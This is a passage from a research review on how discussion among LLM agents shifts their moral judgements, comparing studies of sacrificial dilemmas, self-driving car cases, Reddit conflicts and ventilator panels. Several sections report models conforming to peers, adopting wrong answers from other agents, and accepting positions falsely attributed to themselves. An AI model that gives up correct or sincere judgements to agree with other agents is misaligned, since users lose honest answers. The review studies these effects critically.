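People who make deontological arguments tend to focus on harm and use emotional language and concrete words. The team used automatic tools to look for the same features in the models' arguments. If groups wrote less about harm or with less disgust, that might help explain their higher ratings.

Emotional language did change. One classifier found half as much disgust in group arguments as in solo ones. It labelled more of the group arguments neutral (51%, up from 37%) and slightly more of them fearful (24%, up from 20%). The poster describes this as a shift from disgust to fear, but most of the change was towards neutral language. The other classifier found more approval in groups and less neutral language (62%, down from 82%). It rarely found disapproval in either condition (4% of solo arguments and 1% of group arguments). The only change that both classifiers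 found was a drop in negative language.

Acceptability ratings were slightly lower when arguments emphasised harm. The correlation was −0.19 in the solo condition and −0.16 in both pairs and triads, so harm framing accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ratings. The correlation is also negative in people. However, these correlations do not show whether groups wrote less about harm than single models did, so they cannot explain the boost by themselves.

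The concreteness of an argument's language had almost no correlation with the acceptability ratings. The team scored each argument using published ratings of English words from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete). The correlations with acceptability were 0.08 for solo arguments, −0.03 for pairs and −0.04 for triads. Nearly all the arguments were abstract, with average scores between about 2.0 and 2.6, so the test could not have revealed much.

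The team also expected agents to sound more open to opposing views in a discussion than when writing alone. Instead, agents in discussions used less of the language that makes people seem receptive: hedges, words of positive emotion, "I" and "you". Negations and explicit reasoning, which make people seem less receptive, were also less common. The ratings still rose. Copies of the same model may have had few opposing views to be open to. In the discussion about the two children, for example, the agents agreed almost from the start.

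All of this evidence is correlational. Researchers could test whether the wording affects the ratings by editing the transcripts before the private rating, for example by removing passages about the victim's suffering from some copies and adding such passages to others.

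## Which groups shift and in which direction

Copies of one model usually start a discussion with similar views, so the boost in same-model groups may not extend to groups whose members disagree. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Keshmirian and colleagues called for research on the make-up of groups and suggested giving the agents different starting positions. They did some of this research for the published version, pairing different models, telling agents to reason in a particular moral style, and having a single model debate with itself. Unless otherwise noted, the figures for these experiments come from their conference poster.

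### Pairs of different models

The table shows how discussion affects three kinds of pair, on the same log-odds scale as the main results. The last column again uses a made-up starting point, with 30% of solo ratings at 4 or higher.

| Pair | β | Odds ratio | From 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.29 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Different models | −0.30 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Different sizes | 1.40 | 4.1 | 63% |

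Keshmirian and colleagues list these effects as "Group vs. Solo Contrasts", so a positive number should mean that pairs accept the harm more readily than single models do. If so, pairs of different models ended up less accepting than models judging alone, reversing the boost. People may behave similarly, since Curşeu and colleagues found that human groups reached less utilitarian decisions when their members differed more at the start.

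It is unclear which dilemmas the result applies to. The effect for same-model pairs is 0.29 here but 0.736 in the poster's results for personal dilemmas. Because 0.29 is close to the 0.31 for all dilemmas together, this comparison may combine personal and impersonal dilemmas. If it does, the −0.30 could come mainly from either kind.

The choice of models could also produce a shift by itself. In the July 2025 version, GPT-4.1 and QwQ gave personal dilemmas average solo ratings of 2.66 and 3.56. If both moved to 3.11 in discussion, GPT-4.1 would have become more accepting and QwQ less so, but their average would not have changed. A comparison with solo ratings is therefore fair only if the same models appear equally often in both conditions. Results for each model in each pairing would show whether the accepting models lowered their ratings more than the strict ones raised theirs.

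The result for pairs of different sizes is the largest of the three and the least certain. By the table's convention, a large and a small model together are more utilitarian than single models, with about four times the odds of a higher rating. However, an online summary of the paper by Keshmirian and colleagues describes this result (1.40) as a reversal towards deontology, which would require this row to use the opposite sign convention from the two rows above it. The summary contains at least one error, though, because it gives the 0.31 for all dilemmas as the effect for personal dilemmas.

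The utilitarian reading is therefore more likely, but the poster may contain a mistake. The reported z-value of 9.28 does not match the effect divided by its standard error (1.40/0.17, or about 8.2), and the July 2025 version had several inconsistent signs. If the effect points towards deontology, the share in the last column would fall from 30% to about 10% instead of rising to 63%. The average ratings are worth checking before mixing model sizes to make a group more cautious.

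### Agents told how to reason

Models differ in many ways besides their moral views, so to vary the views alone, Keshmirian and colleagues instructed agents to reason in a deontological, utilitarian or neutral manner. In the two kinds of pair for which they report results, pairs of deontological agents moved towards utilitarian ratings over the discussion (+0.377, p = 0.010), while pairs with one deontological and one utilitarian agent moved away from utilitarian ratings (−0.323, p < 0.0001).

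These figures compare the agents' joint result with their first round, whereas the earlier ones compare groups with single models. The difference matters because the instructions had already changed the ratings before the discussion began. Two agents told to follow moral duties probably started near the bottom of the scale, with more room to rise than to fall. Their rise could be a utilitarian boost, or the instruction could have lost its effect as the transcript grew longer.

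Testing a pair of utilitarian agents would help decide between these explanations. The pair should become more utilitarian or remain highly so if discussion generally makes agents more utilitarian, but should become less utilitarian if the instruction wears off. The poster contains no result for this pair or for two neutral agents.

In the mixed pairs, the utilitarian agent presumably moved further from its opening rating than the deontological one did. A fall in ratings from the first round doesn't establish Keshmirian and colleagues' conclusion that mixing moral frameworks is a promising way to undo the boost. Suppose a model rates an act 3 when alone, but in an instructed pair the utilitarian agent opens with a 6 and the deontological one with a 2. Their average is 4. If the −0.323 is in rating points, their average falls to about 3.7, which is still more accepting than the solo rating.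 To show that mixing removes the boost, the researchers would have to compare the pair's final ratings with solo ratings or with those of an uninstructed pair.

The first round is also an imperfect baseline. If the agents took turns, as in the main experiment, the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before giving its opening rating. Keshmirian and colleagues pool the utilitarian-first and deontological-first discussions, so their figure does not show whether speaking first gives an advantage.

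### One model debating with itself

In the self-debate control, a single model repeatedly criticises and revises its own reasoning. This tests whether extra reflection is enough to cause the boost. Ratings should rise here too if it is, but stay near the solo level if the boost depends on a group.

The poster describes the self-debate control but not its outcome. According to the online summary of the paper by Keshmirian and colleagues, self-debate produced no significant increase in ratings. If correct, that result would count against the idea that writing more about a case is enough to raise ratings. But the summary gives no effect size, and a non-significant result could still be consistent with a rise as large as the 0.29 for same-model pairs. The relevant test is a direct comparison between self-debate and group discussion.

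Even a clear difference between group discussion and self-debate would not show what caused it. A discussion between two copies is close to one model writing under two names, so it differs from self-debate mainly in its instructions. A model in self-debate has to find faults in its argument, while agents in a group work towards a consensus, and in the published example they praise each other at almost every turn. Self-debate might therefore fail to raise ratings because it includes criticism, and a group of agents told to criticise each other might also fail to raise them. Researchers could test this by having one model write all 12 contributions under the group's instructions, and by giving a real pair the instructions for self-debate.

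### Five models and a self-driving car

Mixed groups can also become more utilitarian. Todorov and colleagues found a stronger preference for saving the larger number after five different models debated whom a self-driving car should hit. The cases came from the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people made 40 million such decisions. These cases also vary the characters' species, age, sex, fitness, social status and behaviour in traffic, so the votes reflect preferences about these traits as well as about numbers.

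The researchers estimated how much each attribute changes the probability that a model will spare someone, averaged over the other features of the case. A value of 0 means the attribute makes no difference, and a value of 1 for species means the model always spares humans over animals. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the five models, before and after debate. The last two give the distance from the preferences of people on the website, first for all the private votes together and then for the groups' decisions.

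| Preference for sparing | Before | After | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| More lives | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Higher social status | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Fitter people | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Younger people | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Across all nine attributes, the average distance from human preferences rose from 0.209 to 0.315. Todorov and colleagues attribute the rise to debate, which they say turns moderate preferences into simple rules, such as always saving humans. This explanation fits the first two rows well, but on social status and fitness the groups moved away from human preferences because they gave these attributes less weight. By this measure, a group that stops favouring a doctor over a homeless person becomes less aligned with human preferences, although many people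 would call the change an improvement. The researchers decline to say that the groups' decisions were morally worse.

Most of the increase in distance also comes from how the votes were combined. Individually, the five models were on average 0.28 from human preferences before the debates and 0.31 afterwards. Pooling their private votes brought the result closer to people's preferences because the models erred in different directions and their errors partly cancelled out. After debate, the models had nearly identical preferences, so their errors no longer cancelled out. Only Qwen moved much further from people (0.111 to 0.320), while Llama moved slightly closer.

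The figures for traffic law look suspicious. They imply that four of the five models preferred to spare people who were breaking it, the opposite of the human preference, and that debate strengthened this. A reversed sign in the analysis seems at least as likely as a real preference for sparing them. Correcting the sign would shrink both overall distances but would not remove the increase.

The agents usually favored saving more lives from the start, and they changed their votes in 10.3% of the cases about numbers, compared with 29.8% of those about fitness. Adjusting for the model, the topic and the length of its messages, an agent that began in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote as one that did not.

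This suggests a way to reconcile the results from the car cases with those from the mixed pairs of Keshmirian and colleagues. If discussion pulls agents towards the view most of them already hold, it should make them more utilitarian in car cases, where single models usually save the larger group, and less utilitarian in personal dilemmas, where single models mostly disapprove of the harm. But a pair has no majority, so something else must determine which agent gives way.

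### Which of two models gives way

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied this question in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected 3,272 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept the 1,000 that had divided commenters most. In one post, a woman is annoyed that her partner let his daughter thank only him for a dinner the couple had paid for from their joint account. The models could blame the writer, the other side, both or neither, or ask for more information.

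None of these verdicts is more utilitarian than the others, so the study cannot show that discussion makes models more utilitarian. It is useful because it compares two ways of running the same discussion. In simultaneous debate, each model first gave a verdict without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. In turn-by-turn debate, the second model read the first model's verdict before giving its own.

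When they answered simultaneously, the models differed greatly in how often they revised their first verdict:

| Pair | First model revised | Second model revised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 34.1% | 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini here, but it was apparently easier to sway in turn-by-turn debate with Claude. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in 66.1% of cases when neither could see the other's verdict. In turn-by-turn debate, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 thus apparently moved toward Claude's verdict after reading it, whereas Claude disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often after reading its answer.

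Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model of all the debates to separate these tendencies. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were about 8.3 times as high if it had given the same verdict in the previous round, compared with 4.5 times for Claude and 2.8 times for Gemini. Each agent that had already given that verdict in the current round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 8.7 and Gemini's by 5.2, but barely changed Claude's (1.05). GPT-4.1 therefore tends to keep a verdict it has already given, but readily adopts another agent's if it hasn't given one yet.

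Speaking order also mattered in groups of three, although they reached a consensus in almost every case. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the writer of blame in more than 70% of cases. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

The stated goal of a discussion also affected how often models changed their verdicts. The original prompt made the correct verdict the top priority and told models not to change theirs merely to agree. When a new prompt gave consensus more weight, GPT-4.1's revision rate rose fivefold to roughly 15% with Claude and eighteenfold to roughly 11% with Gemini. Consensus increased much less, from 90.6% to 93.8% with Claude and from 82.6% to 92.7% with Gemini. Some pairs swapped verdicts because each model answered without seeing the other's new verdict.

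The researchers ran each experiment only once, which matters little for averages over 1,000 conflicts but means that any single conflict might end differently on a second run. All three models are also old. But the results are directly relevant to the experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues, who used one of the same models, had agents take turns and asked for a consensus. GPT-4.1 was the strictest of their six models when it judged alone. In a mixed pair, it might keep its partner's ratings low if it speaks first and raise its own to match its partner's if it speaks second. The average over mixed pairs could then depend on which model spoke first, which the single figure of −0.30 doesn't show.

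### Two panels on scarce ventilators

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had two panels of six AI personas debate which patients should receive a limited number of ventilators. The experiment varied the moral viewpoints on the panels but kept the facts of the case the same. Four personas sat on both panels. The other two were a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist on the first panel, and a rule-based Kantian philosopher and a legal adviser on the second.

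Both panels chose a lottery weighted for clinical need and fairness, and neither would take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, but their arguments and voting coalitions differed. With the Kantian and the lawyer present, the debate turned to legal risk, public trust and moral injury (the distress of having to act against one's conscience). The four personas that sat on both panels all ended the second with a different position from the one they reached on the first.

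Zohny concludes that the perspectives on a panel can materially change the outcome. The evidence supports this for the members' positions but not for the policy, which stayed the same. Each panel also debated only once, so some of the four personas might have changed position if the first panel had debated again with the same members. Ten debates per panel would show how much of the difference comes from the new members.

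Withdrawing a ventilator is the part of this case most like a sacrificial dilemma, since it harms one patient to save another. Both panels rejected withdrawal, but without each persona's judgement from before the discussion, we cannot tell whether discussion made them more or less willing to accept it.

### How the experiments compare

The table brings together these experiments and the group studies from earlier sections.

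| Study | Group | Procedure | Cases | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keshmirian and colleagues | Two or three copies of one model | Six rounds in turn, consensus as goal, private rating | Personal dilemmas | More utilitarian |
| As above | As above | As above | Impersonal dilemmas | None found |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | Two different models | Discussion compared with solo ratings | Kind not stated | Less utilitarian |
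| As above | Two models of different sizes | As above | Kind not stated | Probably more utilitarian |
| As above | Two deontological agents | Joint result compared with round one | Kind not stated | More utilitarian |
| As above | One deontological and one utilitarian agent | As above | Kind not stated | Less utilitarian |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | One model | Repeated self-criticism | Kind not stated | Reportedly none |
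| Wu and Deng | Two copies of one model | Repeated judgements until they agree | CNI dilemmas | No clear boost |
| Erisken and colleagues | Six copies of one model | Four rounds | General moral statements | Often towards the ends of the scale |
| Todorov and colleagues | Five different models | Private votes, then up to five rounds | Self-driving car | More utilitarian on numbers |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Two or three different models | Simultaneous or in turn | Everyday conflicts | No utilitarian direction |
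| Zohny | Six personas | One debate per panel | Ventilators | Same policy, no solo comparison |

Researchers have tested several of these variables experimentally, each within a single study. Keshmirian and colleagues varied the directness of the harm and the number of agents in same-model groups, and then the mix of models and moral instructions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen varied the speaking order, the debate format and the weight given to consensus, but only for questions of blame. Zohny varied the viewpoints on a panel.

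Other variables differ only between studies, including the number of rounds, the choice between ratings and votes, and whether the discussion stops once everyone agrees. No team has varied the speaking order or removed the goal of consensus in personal dilemmas and reported the effect on the boost. The results for pairs and triads also cannot safely predict those for larger groups, because in the populations that Flint et al. (2026) studied, the effects of interaction changed in unexpected, nonlinear ways as the number of agents grew.

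The two mixed-model experiments appear to conflict. Pairs of different models became less utilitarian and groups of five became more so, but the studies also used different cases, models and response scales. A single experiment could resolve the conflict by testing the same models, in mixed pairs and mixed groups of five, on both the footbridge and self-driving car cases. If discussion strengthens whatever view the members already share, the groups should move in opposite directions on the two cases. If mixing models makes them more cautious about harm in general, support for sacrificing the smaller number of people should fall in the car cases too.

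## How agents change one another's ratings

Ratings can shift in a discussion because the agents compromise, give in to a majority, read new arguments or reinforce a leaning they already share. Keshmirian and colleagues measured how far ratings rose but did not test which of these processes raised them. Other researchers have studied the processes separately, mostly outside sacrificial dilemmas.

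*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch) tested models on 78 moral dilemmas, including trolley problems. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used everyday ethical conflicts and news topics. Three other studies used medical diagnoses, multiple-choice questions with right answers, and tasks such as choosing between two symbols. None of the five compared the utilitarian judgements models make alone with those they make in groups, so they can suggest explanations for the utilitarian boost but can't confirm one.

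| Process | What changes an agent's rating | Can a group go above its highest opening rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The distance between its rating and the others' | No |
| Conformity | The number of agents that disagree with it | No, if agents only adopt ratings that others hold |
| Persuasion | An argument it had not considered | Yes |
| Amplification | A leaning that all the agents share | Yes |

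### The limits of averaging

Suppose three agents start with ratings of 2, 3 and 4. In the simplest model of averaging, the DeGroot model, each agent moves its rating part of the way towards the mean of the others' ratings in each round. If they move halfway, their ratings are 2.75, 3 and 3.25 after one round, and about 2.94, 3 and 3.06 after two. The ratings converge on 3, the average at the start.

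Some agents may have more influence than others. An agent's new rating is then a weighted average:

new rating = 2a + 3b + 4c

The weights a, b and c cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If everyone listens only to the most accepting agent, c is 1 and the new rating is 4. This is the highest rating possible, so no choice of weights gives 4.5. Further rounds can't raise the rating above 4 either, because they average numbers that already lie between 2 and 4. The same limit holds in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where agents keep giving some weight to their opening opinions.

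Averaging could therefore produce a small boost if the more accepting agents had more influence, but it cannot explain the discussion about the two children, which ended far above both opening ratings.

A single group's ratings can move outside the range of its opening ratings by chance, because copies of a model give varying ratings. If ratings were random draws without ties, a fourth rating would be higher than all of the first three a quarter of the time. But chance would not raise the average across many groups.

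### A pull towards an unstated opinion

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, add another influence to the averaging model. Each agent has an "anchor", an opinion it has not stated but that keeps pulling its answers. Applied to ratings, their model is:

new rating = old rating + α × (neighbour's rating − old rating) + β × (anchor − old rating)

For example, an agent might have a rating of 3, a neighbour at 4 and an anchor at 6. If α and β are both 0.3, its new rating is 3 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 4.2, already higher than both agents' opening ratings. If every agent in the group has an anchor of 6, all their ratings end up at 6.

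Pokharel and Dantu tested the model on a medical task. Three copies of a language model each estimated the probabilities of possible diseases from a list of symptoms, then revised their estimates five times, each time after reading one neighbour's previous answer. In one discussion among copies of Llama 3.1, the estimated probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any agent's first estimate.

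The estimated probability of the correct disease moved more than 0.10 outside the range of the three opening estimates in 77% of Llama's 30 discussions, compared with 23% for Qwen3 and 27% for gpt-oss. With a threshold of 0.02, the share was about 75% for all three models. These small departures are not evidence of an anchor, because each discussion also contains 15 later estimates, and if all 18 were random draws, the highest would be a later one 83% of the time.

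A better test is whether anchors estimated from two discussions of a case help predict a third. For Llama, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation in how estimates changed, while the averaging models explained about 5%. For Qwen3 it did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. The evidence for anchors comes mainly from Llama, and the researchers inferred them from its answers, not from its internals. Llama's groups were also the least accurate, so its anchors didn't generally lead to the right diagnosis.

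An anchor could explain the utilitarian boost only if it were higher than the model's solo rating. For example, safety training might keep a model's first rating low, while a longer discussion brings out a more accepting view of the harm. But an anchor should also raise the rating of a single model that reconsiders its own answer, and self-debate reportedly produced no significant increase.

### Conformity and second thoughts

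An agent that changes its answer after a discussion might have changed it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens with five copies of GPT-4o that answered multiple-choice questions. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions. It reconsidered alone, saw only the other agents' answers, or saw their answers and reasons. This gave 5,200 comparisons, one for each agent and question:

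| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stayed firm alone, but adopted another agent's answer without seeing reasons | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted another agent's answer only when it saw the reasons | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Hao and colleagues call it "strict conformity" when an agent that kept its answer when alone adopts another agent's answer without seeing reasons. This happened in 29.3% of the 3,277 cases in which the agent had kept its answer. Some of these changes, and some of those that occurred only when agents saw reasons, may have happened without another agent's influence, since an agent that keeps its answer once may not keep it every time.

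Seeing reasons did not reliably improve the agents' answers. Of the 487 agents that changed their answers only after seeing reasons, 146 corrected a mistake, 166 gave up a correct answer and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

In a further experiment, a single peer gave GPT-4o a wrong answer. The researchers chose questions on which the model had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64% of cases when it came without an explanation, in 78% when it came with text that resembled reasoning but did nothing to solve the problem, and in 87% when it came with a plausible but wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so less often. It adopted the answer alone in 20% of cases, and the empty text lowered this to 12%, while the plausible argument raised it to 37%.

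The texts also differed in length, which alone may affect ratings. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), an agent made a final decision after reading its peers' views. Its accuracy fell as the opposing peers became more numerous or more capable, or wrote longer arguments.

These results come from questions with right answers, but the control is just as necessary for moral ratings. How often a model changes its answer also depends on how the request for a second answer is worded. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Keshmirian and colleagues invite agents to reconsider in every round of their group prompt, which could also make the agents change their ratings more often.

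### Nearby and distant positions

Wang and Koch's dilemmas include trolley problems, the allocation of scarce resources, punishments and everyday conflicts. Models chose a number from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). For seven of the eight models, the researchers read the probability of each number directly from the model's output. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they estimated it from 20 responses. This method detects a change in a model's position, such as a drop from 90% to 60% certainty, even if its most likely answer stays the same.

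In the first of their three studies, the researchers reminded each model of its earlier answer and added a short argument for a position on the other side of the scale. In one dilemma, a hospital bed can go to a single young adult or to a middle-aged parent of three. A model that leaned towards the parent might read that the young adult probably has more years of life left.

Six models moved 31% to 50% of the way towards a position within two points of their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one four or more points away. Qwen-2.5 moved about 40% of the way in both cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 responded more to distant positions.

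Wang and Koch conclude that models resist views beyond a certain distance from their own. But models would close a smaller share of wider gaps even without resistance, which explains part of the drop. An argument that always moved a model by one point would close 50% of a two-point gap and 20% of a five-point gap. Phi-4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max roughly fit this pattern. The drop was steeper for GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude, which makes real resistance more likely in those models.

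The researchers also suggest that newer models accept a wider range of views, but their estimates don't establish this. They found no reliable threshold for two of the newer models, and the interval for Claude's threshold (3.4 to 4.4 points) largely overlaps GPT-4o's (2.2 to 4.4).

The distance effect remained when Wang and Koch accounted for the quality of the arguments. It largely disappeared on 17 factual questions, where three of four models showed no clear effect.

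If models respond more fully to positions close to their own, a discussion could move them further than a single argument would. In the example about the two children, no rating was more than one point above the previous one. An agent that would have resisted an argument for a 7 at the start may accept a 3, then a 4. Wang and Koch did not test a series of steps like this. The same process could lower ratings just as easily.

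### Who is said to hold the position

In their second study, Wang and Koch gave each model a position it had not favoured and falsely presented it as the model's own earlier answer, the user's or another AI's. In a related test, they named no source and told the model to "consider" the position and evaluate it carefully. The table shows how often the model then gave this position a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured.

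| Model | Own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer | Instruction to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

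Every model moved more readily towards an answer attributed to itself than towards one attributed to another AI. Wang and Koch emphasise this result, but for five of the eight models the instruction had by far the largest effect, possibly because they understood "consider position 3" as a request to answer 3. A line of instructions can therefore change a moral judgement more than another agent's supposed opinion does, which strengthens the case for testing the group prompt separately from the discussion.

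After a model adopted the planted position, the researchers repeated the false claim or instruction and added an argument for the model's original answer. Seven models kept the planted position in 26% to 47% of these cases, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%.

Each agent in a group discussion sees its own earlier ratings in the transcript. An agent that has raised its rating may then defend the new rating because it appears under the agent's name. This would help explain why ratings in the published example never fell, but not why they rose.

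### Allies and opponents

In the third study, the model made a first judgement, three copies of it argued for assigned positions, and the model then judged again. The table shows how often the probability of its original answer was below 50% after the discussion. Claude did not take part.

| Model | 3 supporters | 2 supporters, 1 opponent | 1 supporter, 2 opponents | 3 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
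| GPT-4o | 19% | 10% | 3% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 9% | 9% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 10% | 19% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17% | 11% | 9% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 20% | 56% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 35% | 66% | 85% | 93% |

Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, which Wang and Koch class as less capable, changed their answers as more peers disagreed with them. The other five models usually kept theirs until all three peers disagreed. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models resist a majority better than other models do.

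GPT-4o abandoned its answer more often with three supporters than with one supporter and two opponents. Wang and Koch interpret this as a single ally strengthening the agent's resistance to changing its answer. But some supporters argued for a more extreme position on the same side rather than the agent's exact answer, so an agent that moved from 5 to 7 would count as having abandoned its answer even though it had become more convinced. Separating the changes by direction would show how often supporters pushed the agent further toward the side it already favored.

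Conformity alone is a poor explanation for the boost in groups of identical models. Models answering alone mostly rated direct harm below the midpoint, so an agent that raised its rating would usually face pressure from the majority to lower it again. Conformity could spread a higher rating once most of the group had adopted it, but something else would have to persuade the first few agents to raise theirs.

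### From a slight leaning to a shared verdict

Agents that share a slight preference can turn it into a near-unanimous verdict. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a model from physics. For a choice between two options, its simplest form is:

new balance = tanh[(conformity × current balance + leaning) / noise]

The balance runs from −1, when everyone chooses A, to 1, when everyone chooses B. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result within this range. "Conformity" combines how strongly agents follow one another with how many others they can see, and "noise" is the randomness in their answers.

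Suppose the agents have a slight leaning of 0.1 towards B and a noise of 1. If they ignore one another, about 55% choose B. The share settles at about 60% with a conformity of 0.5, but climbs to about 95% with a conformity of 1.5, because each agent that follows the group gives the others more reason to follow. The change is abrupt in large groups, where it comes when conformity exceeds noise, and more gradual in small ones.

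Okawa tested the model with 11 language models on choices that have no right answer, such as picking O or I, or assigning tasks to Jane or John. In realistic tasks, including investment advice, low temperatures led to a biased consensus within one or two rounds, while higher temperatures weakened it. The model fits the results imperfectly. In the gender task, the estimated conformity of the GPT models was negative, which implies that they lean away from the group, yet copies of a small GPT model still reached a biased consensus.

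Mixing models weakened the effect. In groups of three copies of the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama or DeepSeek), the final balance ranged from −0.7 to 0.5, depending on the leaning that Okawa had introduced. In mixed groups, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Models with different leanings partly offset each other, and models that are less likely to conform slow the shift in the others.

This seems relevant to the finding that pairs of different models showed no boost. But amplification, like a pull towards the majority view, fits the car cases better than personal dilemmas, where it should make identical copies stricter. It could explain the boost in personal dilemmas only if the shared leaning were in how the models argue, such as a habit of finding excuses or agreeing with the previous speaker. Mixing models could then weaken the boost, but that alone would not push ratings below the solo level.

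### What drops out of the discussion

A group may also change its verdict because it stops mentioning facts that support the other side. Wan and colleagues studied this using 710 conflicts from Reddit that human readers had judged differently. They split each story into short facts and marked the ones that could affect the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and was assigned a view on whether the story's writer was in the wrong. The agents, all copies of one model, then discussed the case for three rounds.

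When every agent could read all the others' responses, only 46.5% of the important facts still appeared in any GPT-4.1 agent's response after the third round, compared with 76.7% for Gemini 3 and 78.3% for Qwen 3.5. Writing several responses caused only part of the loss. In the discussions of news topics, GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the important facts, compared with 19.2% when the agents wrote three rounds without reading one another's responses.

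The facts the agents kept tended to be more general than those they dropped. The agents' verdicts also became more alike. Telling the agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly changed how many facts they kept.

These losses may worsen judgements. Wan and colleagues also selected clear cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts, and the groups got 19.2% of them wrong. But group members started with partial information and assigned views, which could have caused some of the errors even if no facts had disappeared.

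The final majority matched the model's own direct answer in 66% to 76% of the ethical cases. Some of these matches are due to chance, since there are only two possible answers, but they suggest that discussion often returns a model to its usual view. This does not fit well with the utilitarian boost, in which groups of identical models move away from their solo judgement.

Agents have few facts to lose track of in a sacrificial dilemma, and the prompt in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment repeats the dilemma in every round. They can more easily lose track of an objection that appears only in the transcript, as they did with the point about the parent's complicity in the discussion about the two children.

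### Testing whether persuasion has a direction

Persuasion is the most promising of the four explanations for ratings that rise from a low starting point, but it can explain the rise only if the arguments for accepting the harm are more numerous or more effective than those against it. More discussion alone is not enough, since some behavioural rules in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* made simulated groups discuss more without making their opinions more extreme.

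Researchers could apply the method of Hao and colleagues to personal dilemmas. Starting from the same rating, an agent would reconsider alone, see only a peer's rating, or see the peer's rating with an argument. The peer's rating would be two points higher in half the cases and two points lower in the rest. If ratings alone moved the agent equally far in both directions but arguments moved it further up than down, persuasion would explain the boost better than conformity would.

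Wang and Koch may already have some of the data needed to test whether an argument for harming one person to save several moves a model further than an equally distant argument against it. They recorded how models responded to arguments on both sides of trolley problems, but analysed the distance between positions and not which side favoured the sacrifice. Labelling the options by side would allow this comparison.

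## What a moral profile does and does not show

In the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o rejected pushing the person in at least 97% of its responses to each of Himmelreich's four prompts. A settled disposition could explain this consistency, but GPT-4o could also have constructed the same answer afresh each time, acquired it in safety training, or repeated the usual verdict on a famous case. A moral profile is the pattern of a model's judgements across kinds of dilemma and measures. The same explanations apply to a whole profile, and they give different reasons to expect the pattern to continue in untested cases.

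### Four readings of a profile

| Reading | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Stable disposition | The same pattern in new stories, question wordings and response formats |
| Answer constructed from the prompt | Different verdicts after changes that make no moral difference |
| Product of safety training | A change in verdicts when one model goes through that training |
| Recall of much-discussed cases | Different verdicts on famous cases and on new cases with the same structure |

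More than one of these can be true. For example, safety training could produce a stable disposition. A model could also have a stable disposition about the footbridge case but make up its answer to the switch case on the spot.

Himmelreich treats each rewording as another attempt to measure the same disposition, and the existence of that disposition as a hypothesis. The reasoning models' consistent answers in the switch case support this hypothesis. A result in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) also supports it. Gemini 3 Flash judged about 100 dilemmas with and without a statement of the consequences, and made the same decision in 88% of them. But this result is ambiguous, because consequences are morally relevant and a model that never changed its decision might be ignoring them.

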